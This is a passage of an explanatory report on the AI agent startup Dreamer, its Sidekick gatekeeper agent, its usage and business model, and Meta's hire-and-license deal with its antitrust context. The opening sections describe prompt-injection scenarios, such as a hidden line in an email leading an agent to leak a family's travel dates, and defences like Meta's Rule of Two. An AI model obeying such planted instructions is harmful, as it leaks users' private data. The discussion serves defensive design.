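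The competition measured whether agents obeyed hidden instructions. It did not test a separate gatekeeper that judges requests from other agents, which was Sidekick's main role here. Such a gatekeeper may do better, since a short request for travel dates need not contain the attacker's original text. But Sidekick tasks also read public web pages, so Sidekick could encounter an attacker's text directly.

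### Limiting the damage

The usual reply is that a system can stay safe even when its model is fooled, if code limits what the model can do. In the school example, the agent might be allowed to email only the address the user had saved for the school office. The hidden line could still fool both the agent and Sidekick, but the travel dates would go to the real school in an odd email, and the attacker would learn nothing.

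Meta's Rule of Two turns this idea into a test for designers. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these abilities in one session:

- It can read material from people it has no reason to trust.
- It can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

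The attack on the inbox assistant would fail if the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, had no access to private messages, or waited for a person to approve each draft. Meta's reasoning does not depend on the model recognising the attack.

The user with the self-completing to-do list had built a system with all three abilities. It took in what other people said in meetings, had records of job candidates, and could introduce people to one another. Each agent might have passed the test alone, but Sidekick connected them, so under Meta's rule the whole chain should have needed a person's approval. Singleton described no such step, and the story's appeal was that the introduction happened automatically.

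Approving one introduction would have taken the user a few seconds. Approval becomes a burden when dozens of agents work in the background all day, and people who see too many requests start to approve them without reading. Meta acknowledged both problems. It said that background work was hard to fit into the rule and that it would continue researching how other AI agents could do the supervising. Less than four months later, Dreamer's product already had Sidekick doing this kind of supervision.

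Meta's later agent, Muse, is also designed on the assumption that the model may be under attack. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) says that Muse runs in an isolated compartment and never sees the user's real passwords or keys. Dreamer's VMs and database rules similarly limited damage. They were strongest at keeping one user's data from other users, and weaker against an agent that used its own user's permissions to harm that user.

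Dreamer does not appear to have published any security test results. Singleton told Latent Space that the arrangement with Sidekick was "working very well" and cited his years of experience protecting important information, but he gave no figures. To judge Sidekick as a gatekeeper, an outsider would need to know how often it let disguised requests through and how often it refused legitimate ones, since refusing every request would prevent leaks but make it useless.

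## How far had Dreamer got by the time of the deal?

Dreamer published few figures about its use, and even fewer about its security. It said that thousands of people had built thousands of agents by the time its staff left for Meta, 34 days after the beta opened. It had not said how many of those people kept using it, or whether anyone was paying. Dreamer had made its scheme for paying outside toolmakers public three days before the staff left.

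### Users and agents

The beta followed about four months of closed alpha, so the first outsiders probably got access around October 2025. Ben reported "strong engagement" during the alpha but gave no number. He had no stake in the company and took no money for the piece, though he openly admired the team.

PYMNTS reports that the count of thousands comes from the team's farewell letter, and The Decoder attributes the number of users to Singleton. The count is so loose that it would fit either 9,000 people and 2,000 agents (about 0.2 agents per person) or 2,000 people and 9,000 agents (4.5 per person). Nearly everyone in the alpha ended up building, so one or more agents each seems more likely, but beta users may have behaved differently.

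Far fewer agents were public. About eleven days before the deal, Singleton told Latent Space that the gallery held "hundreds". Most agents therefore seem to have stayed private, as one would expect of software built for one person or family, which is not much use to others until they change it.

New users had to join a waiting list, which Singleton described as quite long, even though some newsletters called the beta "open" or "public". A Dreamer agent researched each person who signed up, and the company let builders in first. The number of users therefore depended partly on how quickly Dreamer admitted people, so a low number would not prove that few people were interested. A long waiting list would not prove strong interest either, because signing up takes a minute and requires no commitment.

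Retention, the share of users who are still active after some period, would be more informative. Someone who joined on the first day of the beta had only five Saturdays to try a weekend planner before the team left, too few to show whether using it had become a habit. The alpha had run long enough for Dreamer to count how many of its October users were still running an agent in March, but it published no such figure.

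Singleton was wary of this kind of number. He wrote in *Community is a product decision* that early-stage data can be a way of feeling busy while avoiding the question of whether the product works for people. He preferred to watch people use it. His whole team also used Dreamer themselves and wrote down wherever it felt slow, confusing or broken in "friction logs", a practice he had learned at Stripe.

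Meeting users directly makes sense for a product with a few thousand of them. A dashboard can show that 40 people gave up at the same screen, and watching one of them may show why. But Dreamer met its users mainly at events and in its group on the chat service Discord, and people who have quietly stopped using a product don't usually turn up to either.

The only outside measure of interest in Dreamer is its launch on 20 February on Product Hunt, a site where people vote for new products. It received 140 upvotes and four comments and came seventh that day, according to hunted.space (2026), which tracks launches there. One commenter asked whether someone on a small sales team could set up automatic follow-ups without an engineer. The figures show only modest interest among Product Hunt's visitors, who are mostly people who follow technology. Dreamer was meant for people like Singleton's sister,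 so the figures are little guide to its chances with them.

### What people used it for

Personal productivity was the most common use, followed by managing information. The second category, as Singleton described it, covered both private material, such as documents and email, and public material that arrives faster than anyone can read. One of his own agents went through the day's AI news and picked out what he was likely to care about. The team's letter also mentioned learning tools and agents that helped people with health goals.

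Weekend planners and self-completing to-do lists were popular. People also often used agents for "enrichment", which means finding more information about a named person or company. Dreamer had no tool for ZoomInfo, a database of business contacts, so agents mostly searched the public web, and Singleton invited listeners to build one. Some people used Dreamer to translate Chinese podcasts into English.

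People also built small apps for a partner or for their team at work. Dreamer's staff did the same, and Singleton said they more or less ran the company on Dreamer agents. That gave them a good reason to fix faults quickly, but use by Dreamer's own 17-person team doesn't show how well the product suited anyone else.

The accounts from users are positive but second-hand. Singleton told Latent Space that he had lost count of the people who said Dreamer had changed their lives, because they had always had ideas but never an engineer to build them. He also said that the agent made by Andrew, the builder of Attain Finance, began by analysing Andrew's spending and advising him to buy fewer burritos. Andrew admitted that this was how he could save the most.

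### The plan for making money

Toolmakers were to earn money in proportion to how much agents used their tools, but Singleton did not say at what rate, where the money would come from, or what ordinary users would pay.

The arrangement was clearest for premium tools, which charged for each use. Singleton gave the example of a web research tool from Parallel Web Systems that was expensive to run. People building agents got a free trial of such tools, so they could see whether one suited their purpose before paying.

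Everything else cost Dreamer money, from hosting the agents to running the models. A monthly subscription is the usual way to cover costs like these, but it fits agents badly. Suppose that two users each pay $20 a month and that an average run costs a tenth of a cent. One has a planner that runs every Friday, which costs less than a cent a month. The other has 20 agents that each run every hour, or 14,400 times a month, at a cost of $14.40. The second user gets far more out of Dreamer and leaves it $5.60 for wages and toolmakers. (These figures are invented for illustration.)

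swyx raised the general problem in the interview. AI companies start by charging per person and then have to charge for use, he said, and some end up inventing their own currency to do it. He could not see where this would lead. Singleton agreed that it was like the "wild west" and said that Dreamer would be ready for whatever emerged.

People who made agents could not yet earn money from them, though the company was considering ways to make that possible. Singleton cited a saying, which he believed came from Bill Gates, that a company has a platform only if the people using it get more value from it than the company does. He planned to handle payments within Dreamer using Stripe Connect, a service from his former employer that lets a platform take money from customers and pass it on to sellers.

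Payments outside Dreamer were less settled. An agent that completes a to-do list will eventually have to buy something, and several groups were promoting rival standards for how agents should pay. Some toolmakers were already working on tools that moved money. Singleton wanted Dreamer to stay open to all the standards until one or two had won. He compared the situation with the mid-1990s internet, when the web was one of several competing systems and he was also using Gopher, which has since almost disappeared.

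Dreamer had one person negotiating partnerships with the companies whose data and services the tools needed. The best-known partner was Anthropic. Krieger, who had interviewed the founders, headed Anthropic Labs and had co-founded Instagram. Neither Ben nor The Neuron gave the partnership's terms, so it is unclear whether Dreamer got cheaper models, publicity or something else.

### Why Dreamer was paying people to build

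A platform like this needs users, people who make agents and people who make tools, and each group has little reason to join before the others do. For example, Singleton's app for his ski trip to Big Sky, which his friends also used, relied on Ski Bum, a tool that someone in the community had built to give live snow conditions at ski resorts. Sidekick could not have shown him which lifts were open without the tool, and the tool would have earned nothing if nobody had made ski apps.

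Dreamer had solved part of this problem by accident, because most of its users made their own agents. Tools were harder for them to make, since connecting a bank or a live data feed still took an engineer, and engineers had plenty of other platforms they could build for.

With thousands of users, Dreamer would not have drawn many tool makers by paying them according to usage. If 500 people each used a tool 20 times a month and its maker earned one cent per use, the maker would get $100 a month. The $10,000 prize for the best tool equals more than eight years of that income. Singleton wrote that many of the best MCP server builders did it purely for love, with little to sustain the habit.

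Dreamer's other offer, Builders in Residence, was for people who made agents. Dreamer named it after the residencies that some companies give to artists, and the team had also talked about Lego's master builders. Applicants would skip the waiting list and build an agent. Dreamer would then pay a few of the most creative applicants to make more, working directly with its staff, who would build any missing parts for them.

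Both offers were still open when Latent Space published the interview on 20 March, three days before the deal. Latent Space later added a note that this was the team's last interview before the announcement.

### Success or retreat?

The founders presented the move as a faster way to get billions of people making software, and this claim has some merit. Singleton was spending much of his time meeting users and talking to them on X and LinkedIn. This was a good way to learn what people wanted, but it would have been slow to reach a billion of them. In Latent Space's *[AINews] Dreamer joins Meta Superintelligence Labs* (2026), the podcast's makers were surprised by the news but "not at all disappointed". They had loved the product, but thought any consumer AI business was bound to be "a long slog" and that Meta's help with distribution would be very welcome.

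The same remark also supports a less flattering account, that Dreamer had plenty of money but gave up on a hard market after five weeks. At a generous guess of $500,000 a year for each of its 17 employees, the $56 million it had raised would have paid them for more than six years. Its bills for models and servers are unknown, but it was probably not about to run out of cash. It could have waited to see whether the prize brought in good tools and whether beta users stayed.

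Arora's phrase "shifting sands", quoted in a Bloomberg report carried by The Star, suggests why waiting might have looked dangerous. On the day Dreamer's beta opened, Ben's newsletter also reported that Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw, was joining OpenAI to bring agents into its main products. Around the time of the Meta deal, Anthropic released a preview in which Claude could operate a Mac's mouse, keyboard and screen. The companies whose models Dreamer relied on were starting to pursue the same customers, and they already had far more customers than Dreamer did.

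The investors' profit is some evidence that the deal was not a rescue, because startups that sell when they are failing usually return less than their backers put in. But no one has published the amount, and "more than their investment" could mean a gain of 5% or 500%. Meta was also competing hard for people who could build agents, and might have paid well for this team even if its product had hardly any users.

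By the team's count, which nothing public contradicts, a few thousand people used Dreamer. That is a tiny number for a consumer product, and the launch on Product Hunt was quiet, but the company was deliberately limiting its numbers with a waiting list. Nothing public shows that those users would have stayed, or that enough of them would have paid to cover the cost of their agents. The team left before it could have learned either from the beta, so the timing of the deal is better evidence of how the founders and their backers saw the competition than of what users thought of the product.

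## What did Meta get, and what stayed with Dreamer?

Meta got Dreamer's staff and permission to use its technology. Dreamer remained a separate company and kept ownership of its code. For a few hours on the day of the deal, news coverage included the incorrect claim that Meta had hired the staff without getting the technology, and some later coverage repeats it.

### "People but not technology"

Bloomberg reported in an early version of its story that, according to a person familiar with the matter, the deal did not include Dreamer's technology. Suresh (2026) relayed the claim in *Meta Hires Ex-Google, Ex-Stripe Dreamer Team Sans Tech For Superintelligence Push*, published on Stocktwits, a site for retail investors, at 4:09 p.m. New York time on 23 March.

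Bloomberg kept revising the story and published its third update at 7:03 p.m. By 8:02 p.m., SiliconANGLE was using Bloomberg's reporting to describe a deal that gave Meta a non-exclusive licence. The full text in The Star also includes the licence. It no longer includes the earlier claim, and it has no note about the change.

Dreamer's own account is the best reason to believe the later version. The team wrote in its farewell letter that the company was licensing its technology to Meta, PYMNTS reported. On X, Singleton also described the staff's move as part of a licensing agreement, according to heise online. He spoke under his own name and, as Dreamer's chief executive, knew what it had agreed to, while the early claim rested on one unnamed person.

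Bloomberg has not explained the change, so we can only guess, but it may have started as a misunderstanding. Someone close to the talks could truthfully have said that Meta was not buying the technology, and a reporter could have taken this to mean that Meta would not get to use it. The two are easy to confuse, but a company can use technology without owning it, just as a streaming service can show a film that the studio still owns.

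Meta licensed Dreamer's technology, so Singleton's team did not have to leave its work behind. Antara reported in *Meta Strengthens AI Arsenal* that Meta did not acquire the technology and was interested in the team's expertise instead. The first claim is correct if "acquire" means "buy", but the article would give readers the impression that the team had to abandon its work.

### The terms, and who gave them

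Neither company has published the contract. The known details come from Wang's internal post, statements by Singleton and his team, and one person who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously.

| Term | Source | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| The team joins MSL | Wang's post, Singleton and the team's letter | Both sides agree |
| Meta may use Dreamer's technology | Singleton and the team's letter | Dreamer's side, on the record |
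| The licence is non-exclusive | One unnamed person | Unconfirmed |
| Dreamer remains a separate legal entity | The same person | Unconfirmed, but fits the licence |
| Investors get back more than they put in | The same person | Unconfirmed |
| Price | None | Undisclosed |

Several outlets reported the unconfirmed terms, which can make the terms look better supported than they are. SiliconANGLE, for instance, presented the non-exclusive licence and the separate entity as fact, but it was summarising Bloomberg.

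The claim that Dreamer remains a separate entity is the easiest of the three to believe, because the company could hardly license its technology to Meta unless it still existed and owned something. The claim that investors made a profit is harder to check. Anyone who knew about it probably worked for one of the companies, a backer or an adviser, and most of those people would have wanted the deal to look like a success.

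It is also unclear who "the team" included. Dreamer had a fourth co-founder, Ficus Kirkpatrick, whom SiliconANGLE's *New startup named /dev/agents led by Ex-Google, Meta tech leaders raises $56M* (2024) lists as chief technology officer. He had been an engineer on the original Android team and later a vice-president at Meta, working on virtual and augmented reality. Bloomberg's March 2026 story names Singleton, Barra and Jitkoff as the founders moving to Meta and does not mention Kirkpatrick. He may have left Dreamer before the deal, in which case the whole staff could have moved without him.

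Meta had little reason to publish the price. US-listed companies generally have to disclose a deal only if it is large enough to matter to investors. Suresh gives Meta's planned capital spending for 2026 as $115 billion to $135 billion. Even a payment of $500 million would have been less than 0.5% of that.

### What a non-exclusive licence permits

A licence is permission to use the owner's property in agreed ways. Under a non-exclusive licence, Dreamer could license the code behind Sidekick to Meta in March and to one of Meta's competitors in April. An exclusive licence would have prevented Dreamer from granting the same rights to anyone else.

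The licence let Singleton's team continue working with Dreamer's code at Meta, within whatever limits the contract sets. Engineers who change jobs can take their skills with them, but not their old employer's code. Without permission, the team would have had to rebuild anything like Sidekick from scratch, taking care not to copy what they remembered.

The public accounts do not show whether Meta may alter Dreamer's code, whether it may put the code into products for billions of people, or when its permission to use the code ends. They also do not define "technology", which could mean everything Dreamer had written or only certain parts.

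The licence could not give Meta a complete working copy of the service, because some parts were not Dreamer's to license. The models came from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, the sub-agents used Anthropic's kit, and outsiders had built tools such as Ski Bum and Attain Finance. Meta would have needed to make its own agreements for these parts or replace them.

Dreamer was formally free to look for other customers, but it had lost nearly everything that would attract them. About six people had built the core of the product, and the entire staff had gone to Meta. Customers who license complex software usually want someone to install, explain and repair it, and Dreamer had nobody left to do that or to negotiate a sale.

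The software would also have become outdated quickly. Dreamer was changing every week before the deal, and it depended on outside models and services that keep changing. If a bank changes how it sends account data, for example, someone has to update the tool that reads it.

Dreamer had plenty of documentation for its development kit, but it was written for people building agents on the platform. A new owner or licensee taking over the platform would need to know how the memory system and databases worked underneath, and why the team had abandoned its earlier designs.

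Coding agents have made it much easier to take over unfamiliar software, which weakens this argument somewhat, but they have also made it easier to write a rival product without paying for a licence. Either way, Meta probably lost very little by having a non-exclusive licence, because it was the only licensee that also employed the people who had written the code.

### What the investors got back

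Dreamer had raised $56 million in November 2024, when it was still called /dev/agents. Index Ventures led the round with CapitalG, an investment fund owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. If Bloomberg's source was right, CapitalG made a profit when a group of former Google executives went to work for Meta.

The backers funded a plan for a platform that would give developers the tools to build agents, as CapitalG described it in its announcement, *Dreamer: The Operating System for AI Agents* (2024). Singleton made the same case at the time. PYMNTS's *Google Vets Raise $56 Million to Give AI Its 'Android-Like Moment'* quotes him telling Bloomberg that, for a developer, "it's just too hard to build anything good". The product that opened to the public 15 months later was mainly for people who were not developers.

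The valuation of $500 million also comes from an unnamed person who spoke to Bloomberg, this time in 2024. CapitalG's announcement gives the amount raised but no valuation. Sacra's */dev/agents*, a profile from a firm that researches private companies, describes the $500 million as "post-money", meaning that it includes the new cash. On that basis, the investors' share of the company was:

$56 million ÷ $500 million = 11.2%

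"More than their investment" means that the investors together got back more than $56 million, with no upper limit given. Even a 5% gain would fit that description. Over the 16 months between the 2024 funding round and the deal, that is less than 4% a year, which would disappoint a venture fund.

The more than $56 million received for 11.2% of Dreamer implies a total of more than $500 million for the whole company only if everyone received money in proportion to the shares they owned. Investors in startups usually hold preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back before founders and employees receive anything from a sale. Dreamer's share terms are not public, and the parties to a deal like this can also negotiate their own split.

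Two hypothetical payouts show how much difference this makes. In the first, the investors take $60 million before anyone else gets a share. In the second, everyone receives money in proportion to their ownership.

| Illustration only | Investors first | By ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Total paid out | $70 million | $600 million |
| Investors receive | $60 million | $67.2 million |
| Founders, staff and others receive | $10 million | $532.8 million |
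| Investors' gain | 7% | 20% |

Both match what Bloomberg's source said, but the second total is more than eight times the first. If Dreamer had instead divided the $70 million by ownership, the investors would have received $7.8 million and lost most of their money.

Meta may even have paid less than $56 million. Dreamer was a small company that had raised its money only 16 months earlier, so it probably still had a good part of it. Suppose that $30 million was left in the bank and that the company could hand all of it to its investors. A little over $26 million from Meta would then have been enough to put them in profit. (The $30 million is also invented, since Dreamer did not publish its accounts.)

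The licence fee would not have been Meta's only cost. Founders and employees can take much of their reward from such a deal as salary and shares in their new employer. No report gives the pay Meta offered the Dreamer team, so the deal could cost Meta far more than the investors received.

### Wang's investment

Wang, the head of the division that hired the team, was among those who stood to profit. He had invested his own money in the 2024 round, alongside other individuals such as Arora and Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. He did not join Meta until June 2025 and could hardly have invested with this deal in mind, but by March 2026 he had a personal interest in a decision that concerned his own division.

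The amount involved may have been small. If he had invested $250,000, for example, he would have owned 0.05% of Dreamer, and a 20% gain would have earned him $50,000. (The investment and the gain are both hypothetical.) Heise online reported that Meta had paid his previous company $14.3 billion for a 49% stake, so $50,000 would mean little to him.

Even a small stake raises a question of fairness. Wang had known the Dreamer founders for well over a year, and other startups working on agents had no such connection at Meta. He might also have found it harder than a stranger would to tell the founders, or his fellow investors, that Dreamer was not worth the price. But an early investor gets to see closely how a team works, which is useful to know before hiring all of it. Wang was also not the only senior person at Meta to look at the product, since the founders had shown it to Zuckerberg and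 Friedman.

The standard ways to handle a conflict like this are for the executive to declare the stake to the company's lawyers, leave the price to someone else, or give up any profit. There appears to be no public record of whether Wang did any of these. Meta declined to comment on the deal and does not seem to have addressed his investment since. Dreamer's backers had named him as an investor when they announced the round, and Singleton thanked him publicly on the day of the deal.

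### The service, the users' data and the prize

The least documented part of the story is what happened to Dreamer after its staff left. There seems to be no public notice of whether the service closed, what users could do with their agents, or who now manages the company. PYMNTS published passages of the team's letter, but they are about what users had built and what the team would do at Meta.

*software for one*, a newsletter essay about the deal, puts it most bluntly: "Meta hired the team and Dreamer is gone." The essay offers no evidence for this, such as a closing date or a message to users. It may well be right about the product, since a service with no staff is unlikely to last long. But if "Dreamer" means the company, the statement contradicts Bloomberg's source, who said that Dreamer remained a legal entity. A company can exist for years with no product or employees, to hold a licence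 agreement and pay its shareholders.

Users had more to lose than they would with an ordinary app. Their agents ran on Dreamer's servers, so a family's weekend planner, for example, would stop working once the company shut those servers down. People who knew how to use the command line could download an agent's code, but it relied on Dreamer's tools and on Sidekick, so it would have needed a good deal of rewriting to run anywhere else. An agent's data would have been easier to save because it was all in a single SQLite file, but only if Dreamer gave people a way to download the file and enough time to do it.

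Dreamer also held private information, including emails, calendars, financial records and whatever Sidekick had stored about each user. None of the reports of the deal mentions a transfer of this data to Meta. A licence to use the code for Sidekick's memory would not by itself give Meta the right to read what was stored there. If Dreamer stayed a separate company, it would normally have kept the data and the duty to protect it. But the people who knew how to run those systems, or how to safely delete everything in them, now worked for Meta. Dreamer does not appear to have said publicly whether they kept helping for a while or someone new had to learn the job.

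The $10,000 prize for the best tool had a deadline of 15 April, 23 days after the deal. Dreamer was still inviting entries in *Community is a product decision*, less than a week before its staff left. Latent Space had told its listeners about the prize and a chance to skip the waiting list. When it added a note to the episode after the news broke, it did not say whether either offer still stood.

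Dreamer could presumably have afforded the prize, and the company had made the promise, so the staff's move to Meta did not by itself end it. There seems to be no announcement of a winner or a cancellation. The same is true of the Builders in Residence programme.

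## Why hire a team and license its technology instead of buying the company?

If Meta had bought Dreamer, it would also have taken on the company's obligations, including those involving the prize, users' private data and any contracts with toolmakers. A hire-and-license deal leaves those with the startup. It also usually falls outside the US law that requires companies to report large acquisitions to the government before completing them. The Decoder wrote that Meta had probably chosen this form to avoid an antitrust review of whether the deal would harm competition. Nobody involved has confirmed that. The explanation is plausible, but Dreamer may have been cheap enough for Meta to buy without having to report the deal.

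### How the deal works

In an ordinary acquisition, the buyer pays the shareholders for their shares and then owns the company. In a hire-and-license deal, the buyer makes one agreement with the company and separate ones with its people. The steps usually go like this:

1. The buyer and the startup's board agree on a licence and a fee, and the buyer offers jobs to the people it wants.
2. The buyer pays the fee to the company, not to its shareholders.
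3. The staff resign and join the buyer. Their pay may include a signing bonus and shares in the buyer that they receive over several years, if they stay.
4. The startup pays its debts. Its board then decides how much of the remaining money to hand to shareholders, and investors with preferred shares usually come first.
5. The startup carries on with whoever is left, sells what remains, or exists only on paper.

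The law firm Torys describes what is left after such deals as "effectively a shell company" (*US antitrust regulators concerned with “acqui-hiring” in the tech sector*, 2026).

| | Buying the company | Hire-and-license deal |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The buyer may have to wait for a merger review | The buyer can usually start at once |
| Debts, lawsuits and contracts | They come with the company | They stay with the startup |
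| Technology | The buyer owns it and can keep it from rivals | The buyer may use it, and so may other licensees |
| Staff | Most keep their jobs under a new owner, at least at first | Only those with an offer can move |
| US merger review | The buyer must file a report above a certain size | Usually no report, at any price |

Hiring a team and licensing its technology also has drawbacks. Competitors may be able to license the same code, and the startup may owe tax on the fee before its shareholders get anything, whereas in a share purchase the buyer pays them directly. Merger rules are the most obvious possible reason for a buyer to accept these drawbacks.

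### What US companies have to report

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act (HSR Act) of 1976, companies must report large acquisitions to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice. They submit a form with information about the deal and their businesses, then wait while officials decide whether to investigate further. This first review usually lasts 30 days (FTC, 2026), and an in-depth investigation takes longer.

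The FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* sets the main threshold for reporting an acquisition in 2026 at $133.9 million, effective 17 February, five weeks before the Dreamer deal. Deals above $535.5 million must be reported unless an exemption applies. Between the two figures, a deal must be reported only if the companies are also big enough, a condition that Bracewell's *FTC Announces HSR Notification Threshold and Filing Fee Increases for 2026* calls "size of person". Meta always meets its half of the condition, and a software startup meets the other half if it has at least $26.8 million in total assets.

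These rules apply to purchases of voting shares or assets, and of controlling stakes in businesses that are not corporations. Employees are not assets, because they are free to resign and a company cannot sell them. Hiring them therefore needs no report, even if the whole staff moves on the same day.

A licence is less clear-cut, though an exclusive one comes close to a sale. In a question to officials that the FTC has released, a company's adviser cites earlier staff guidance that treats the US part of an exclusive licence as an asset. The FTC's staff have long not treated non-exclusive licences as assets, whatever the price, according to *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026), an article by the law firm HSF Kramer. This allowed the chipmaker Nvidia to agree to pay a reported $20 billion to Groq, a startup that designs chips for running AI models, without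 filing a report.

A deal that companies don't have to report to antitrust officials can still be illegal. The Clayton Act bans acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition, and officials can challenge one after it has closed. But they may find out late and then have to separate what the companies have already combined. That would be particularly hard with engineers who have spent months working on their new employer's products.

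### From small rescues to billion-dollar deals

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that acqui-hires in Silicon Valley go back at least to the 2000s and had often involved only a handful of engineers. Many were a soft landing for struggling startups. In Fortune (2024), law professor John Coyle describes the typical acqui-hire as a way for founders to save face, because they can present it as a success instead of closing the business.

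Since 2024, large technology companies have used hire-and-license deals for startups that were not obviously failing. US Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) listed the main deals in a letter urging the FTC and the Justice Department to examine them.

| Date | Buyer and startup | Reported value | What the buyer got |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Microsoft, Inflection | About $650 million | A licence and most of the staff |
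| June 2024 | Amazon, Adept | Not given | A licence and the co-founders |
| August 2024 | Google, Character.AI | Not given | A licence and the co-founders |
| June 2025 | Meta, Scale AI | $14.3 billion | 49% of the company and its chief executive |
| July 2025 | Google, Windsurf | $2.4 billion | A non-exclusive licence, two co-founders and research staff |
| December 2025 | Nvidia, Groq | $20 billion | A non-exclusive licence, the founder, the president and other staff |

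The value of the Groq deal is uncertain. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) puts it at $17 billion.

Microsoft hired nearly everyone at Inflection, which made a chatbot called Pi, but didn't buy the company, which remained independent. Less than a year before the deal, Inflection had raised about $1.3 billion at a valuation of $4 billion, according to the National Association of Attorneys General.

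The Scale AI deal differs from the others because Meta bought shares. Meta paid for a stake in the company as well as for Wang, so it gains if Scale AI does well and loses if it does badly. US merger law was written to cover share purchases. Whether Meta had to report this one would have depended partly on whether the shares carried voting rights, which neither Warren and colleagues nor heise online reported. Nothing public suggests that Meta bought any shares in Dreamer.

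A part-owner can also drive away customers. Scale AI prepared training data for Meta's competitors, and several, including Google, its largest customer, left after the deal because they saw Scale as part of a rival. Dreamer had no large customers to lose, but nine months before his division hired its team, Wang had seen firsthand how such a deal could hurt the company left behind.

### How regulators have responded

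The clearest ruling came from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which opened an inquiry into the Inflection deal in July 2024. Its decision of 4 September, *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), found that the deal counted as a merger even though Microsoft had not bought the company.

British law made it easier to treat such a deal as a merger. The test is whether two "enterprises" have stopped being distinct, and an enterprise can be just part of a company's business activities. The CMA reasoned that AI technology soon becomes obsolete unless someone keeps developing it, so the developers are the core of the business. Microsoft had hired Inflection's team and could use Inflection's technology, so the team could continue its old plans inside Microsoft. The CMA added that hiring a team with the right know-how might be enough even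 without a licence.

The deal also had to be large enough for the CMA to review. Microsoft and Inflection together had more than 25% of UK web visits to chatbots, but only because the CMA counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's, given Microsoft's influence over OpenAI. Inflection added at most five percentage points.

The CMA decided that it had the power to block the deal but cleared it, finding no realistic prospect that losing Inflection as a competitor would substantially harm consumers. Pi had few users and had struggled to keep them, and competitors could easily have copied its best features.

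Much of this reasoning would fit Dreamer. Its whole team moved with a licence to the technology, and its stated aim of giving everyone the power to create software closely resembles Inflection's aim of "creating personal AI for everyone". But Dreamer had only a few thousand users worldwide, so the deal might have failed the British size test. If it had passed, the CMA would probably have cleared it for the same reasons it cleared the Inflection deal.

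The European Commission also began to look at Inflection, as Bird & Bird's *When does the hiring of another company's staff require merger control approval* explains. In September 2024, the EU's highest court limited the Commission's power to review deals that member states could not review themselves. By August 2025, the Commission was encouraging member states to refer acqui-hires to it, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026).

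US officials have warned about these deals more often than they have ruled on them. The FTC opened an investigation into the Inflection deal in 2024, and the Justice Department later began examining Google's deal with Character.AI. In January 2026, Ferguson announced that the FTC would look more closely at the practice as a whole. According to WilmerHale, he said the agency could not write a "one-size-fits-all rule" but might issue guidance.

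By the time Meta hired Dreamer's team, the subject was getting plenty of attention:

- On 18 March, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, told Godoy, a Reuters reporter, that attempts to get round merger review were a "red flag".
- On 23 March, the day of the Dreamer deal, Warren's office publicised a letter asking Nvidia whether it had structured the Groq deal to avoid antitrust law.
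- On 25 March, the FTC and the Justice Department asked the public whether they should change the reporting rules.
- On 26 March, the FTC's top antitrust official said such deals appeared designed solely to avoid merger reporting, according to Koenig (2026), in *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*.

The request for comments covered many kinds of merger but specifically mentioned licences combined with hiring that leave a startup existing in name but unable to compete. According to *FTC and DOJ Launch Joint Public Inquiry Into HSR Act Premerger Notification Requirements* (Powell, Korn and colleagues, 2026), any new rules may be years away. They would also be hard to write, because companies license software and hire each other's engineers every day. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) warned that a broad rule could lead to a very large number of reports on ordinary business.

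The Justice Department's inquiry into Groq became public in September 2026. Reuters, citing the New York Times, reported that officials had sent Nvidia a formal demand for information and might fine it, but would probably not undo the deal. Nvidia defended the deal as good for innovation and consumers. *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal to avoid antitrust review* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that those benefits don't explain why Nvidia chose the structure. Stanciuc also expects the case to be hard to prove, because a non-exclusive licence does not transfer control of a company. No US agency appears to have commented publicly on Dreamer.

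### Was Meta avoiding a review?

The answer depends first on the price, which is undisclosed. Meta could have bought Dreamer for, say, $70 million without reporting the deal to US antitrust regulators, but at $600 million it would almost certainly have had to file.

At Dreamer's 2024 valuation of $500 million, the need for a US antitrust filing would have depended on whether the startup still had $26.8 million in assets. It probably did, but its accounts are not public. Pay for the staff's future work would not normally count towards the purchase price, so Meta could have spent a lot on the deal and still have legally made only a small purchase.

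Filing the report would have been cheap, since the FTC's fee for a $500 million acquisition is $110,000. Meta would have cared more about the delay and about giving officials an early look at its plans.

Meta has reason to be wary of antitrust reviews. The FTC and 46 states sued it over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, years after the deals closed. The FTC quoted messages in which Zuckerberg wrote, about buying emerging rivals, that "what we're really buying is time". Meta won the FTC's case at trial, but only after long litigation. However, it had bought Moltbook shortly before hiring Dreamer's team, so it was not avoiding acquisitions altogether.

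Companies can sometimes legally avoid a report on purpose. HSF Kramer notes that they may deliberately price an acquisition just under the reporting threshold. But they may not disguise an acquisition to avoid a report. Under Rule 801.90 of the HSR regulations, officials can ignore a structure that companies used for that purpose and judge the deal by its substance.

They applied the rule to Canon's purchase of a medical business from Toshiba in 2016. Toshiba needed the money before its financial year ended, which left no time for a review. Canon paid $6.1 billion in March, mostly for options to take over the voting shares later, while a specially created company held those shares. Canon used the options in December, after the review. In 2019, Canon and Toshiba each agreed to pay a $2.5 million penalty.

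The FTC's staff later explained that they look at where the benefit of a deal's structure comes from. Toshiba had an honest reason to want its money quickly, but it managed this only by delaying the report. By this standard, "we wanted the team sooner" would be a poor defence for Meta if it saved that time by skipping a review. A better defence would be that Meta wanted to leave Dreamer's contracts and users' data behind, because it would have gained that advantage whether or not it had to file.

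HSF Kramer argues that hire-and-license deals do not normally break the rule. Canon ended up owning the business whose purchase it had disguised, whereas Nvidia never took ownership of Groq. The firm writes for companies that make such deals, and FTC officials are clearly more concerned about them. The firm also allows an exception when a startup dissolves after granting a licence, because a licence that is non-exclusive on paper may then be exclusive in practice. Dreamer's entire staff left, so it comes closer to this exception than Groq, which kept operating its cloud service.

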